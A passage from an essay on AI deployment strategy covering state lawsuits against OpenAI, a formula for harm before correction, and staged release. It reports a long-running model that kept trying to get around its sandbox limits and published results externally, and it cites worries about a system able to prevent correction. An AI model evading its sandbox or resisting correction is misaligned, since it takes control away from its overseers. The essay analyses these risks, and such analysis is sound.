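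A developer can partly obtain consent by recruiting volunteers for an early release and telling them about known faults. OpenAI planned such a phase after the GPT-4o episode. A volunteer trial would not protect people outside it, but closed development does not always protect them either. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to be a target for OpenAI's agents. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the testing behind a security breach until it could show that such tests were safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

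### The state lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of presenting harmful products as safe. (Hendrix also coauthored *Safeguarding AI*, the 2023 report that recommended testing in the lab.) The states allege that ChatGPT helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also allege that OpenAI hurried from one model to the next without enough safety testing and collected children's data without proper consent.

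Florida had sued OpenAI in June. The state Attorney General's Office accused the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The company requires users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. It said that its model for teenagers reduces exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "no system can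 be perfect" and reports that it would work with experts on further safeguards. OpenAI also asked for policies that cover the whole industry instead of one company.

The states still have to prove their allegations. Even if they succeed, the cases will not show that iterative deployment must fail, because the main charge is deception, and a company can release models early while being honest about the risks. The more damaging allegation for the strategy is that OpenAI was slow to correct a known problem. In 2023 the company called child protection a critical focus and was looking into age verification. More than three years later, the states allege that it still doesn't take appropriate steps to find out whether users are children.

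A developer can learn that a chatbot may give bad advice to a suicidal teenager without releasing it to the public. Closed testing might still have missed some of the harms in the complaints, since some may depend on a vulnerable person having a long conversation.

### How much harm comes before a correction

Even a prompt correction comes after someone has reported a problem. Suppose a developer notices a fault after K complaints, and a fraction q of the people harmed complain. Let r be the share of conversations in which the fault does harm, u the number of conversations a day, and f the number of days needed for a repair. If each harmful conversation affects a different person, the number of people harmed is about

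K/q + r × u × f

The first part does not depend on how many people use the model. If the developer needs 20 complaints to notice the fault and 1 percent of victims complain, the fault will harm about 2,000 people before the developer notices. If it harms someone in one of every million conversations, a service with a billion conversations a day will reach that total in two days, while a limited release with 1 percent of the traffic will take 200 days.

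If the repair takes two more days, the fault will harm another 2,000 people in the full release but only 20 in the limited one. In this example, the limited release halves the total harm but takes more than six months to reveal the fault. An open-weight model with the same abilities might appear before then.

The formula also shows why complaints are a poor way to find some harms. If a chatbot has drawn someone into a delusion, that person may not think anything is wrong, so q may be close to zero. The developer then has to look for the harm by examining conversations or following volunteers over time.

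Correction also works badly for irreversible harm. When OpenAI's long-running model published its results on GitHub, the company quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method, and a series of new records relied on it. That did little damage because the method only made it quicker to train a small language model. A recipe for a weapon could spread in the same way. For such harms, the first part of the formula may be intolerable even if only one person has to complain.

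OpenAI accepts that some models may be too risky for ordinary release. In its 2025 post, it said it might test such a model in controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release its outputs rather than the model itself. This is a reasonable reply, but it means OpenAI would give up early public release in the cases where a mistake would be worst.

### From small failures to large ones

The hope that lessons from weak models will carry over to strong ones has the least evidence behind it. The blogger TheZvi argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that precautions may stop working when a new model differs from earlier ones in some important way, and that developers who wait for visible harm while AI improves exponentially will inevitably respond too late. If a danger doubles every four months and a response takes a year, the danger will be eight times as large by the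 time the response is ready.

OpenAI's long-running model illustrates the first concern. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this more capable model often kept trying to get around them. The earlier models had behaved well partly because they were less persistent.

The same case supports OpenAI's reply, because the company noticed the change during limited use and corrected it before expanding access. But in a 2025 post, OpenAI called old lessons "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Tangermann reported that in the autumn of 2026 the company paused development of its frontier models after its next one showed too many signs of dangerous behavior.

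That reply works as long as the first serious failure leaves people able to respond. It does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who worried about a system that could prevent any correction. Experience with weaker models may make such a failure less likely, for instance by improving monitoring, but a record of successful corrections is weak evidence about a failure that nobody could correct.

### Combining private testing with public use

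Leading developers already combine the two strategies. They look for the gravest dangers in private, give the model to a limited group, and then offer it to the public with filters and monitoring. Anthropic followed roughly this order between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6.

This order makes sense if each stage deals with the harms it is suited to. Private tests should cover weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, because even one failure in public could be too many. A limited release can reveal problems in realistic work among people who know they are using a new model. Public use can then expose rarer faults, provided they are mild enough to correct afterward. Sutskever's change of view fits this order, since he came to favor gradual release without giving up on careful research beforehand.

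A company can also let others benefit from a model's work while keeping the model private. OpenAI did this in 2026 when it announced that the long-running model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This approach suits discoveries that experts can check, but not services that people use for their own purposes.

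The combination still needs a rule for moving from one stage to the next. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. That would move some of the burden of proof back to the developer, as defenders of closed development want.

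Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, since a threshold can be a real limit if someone enforces it. But he also noted that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for progress. Perplexity could help show when a model has reached a threshold, but not whether its safeguards are good enough for it to go beyond that threshold.
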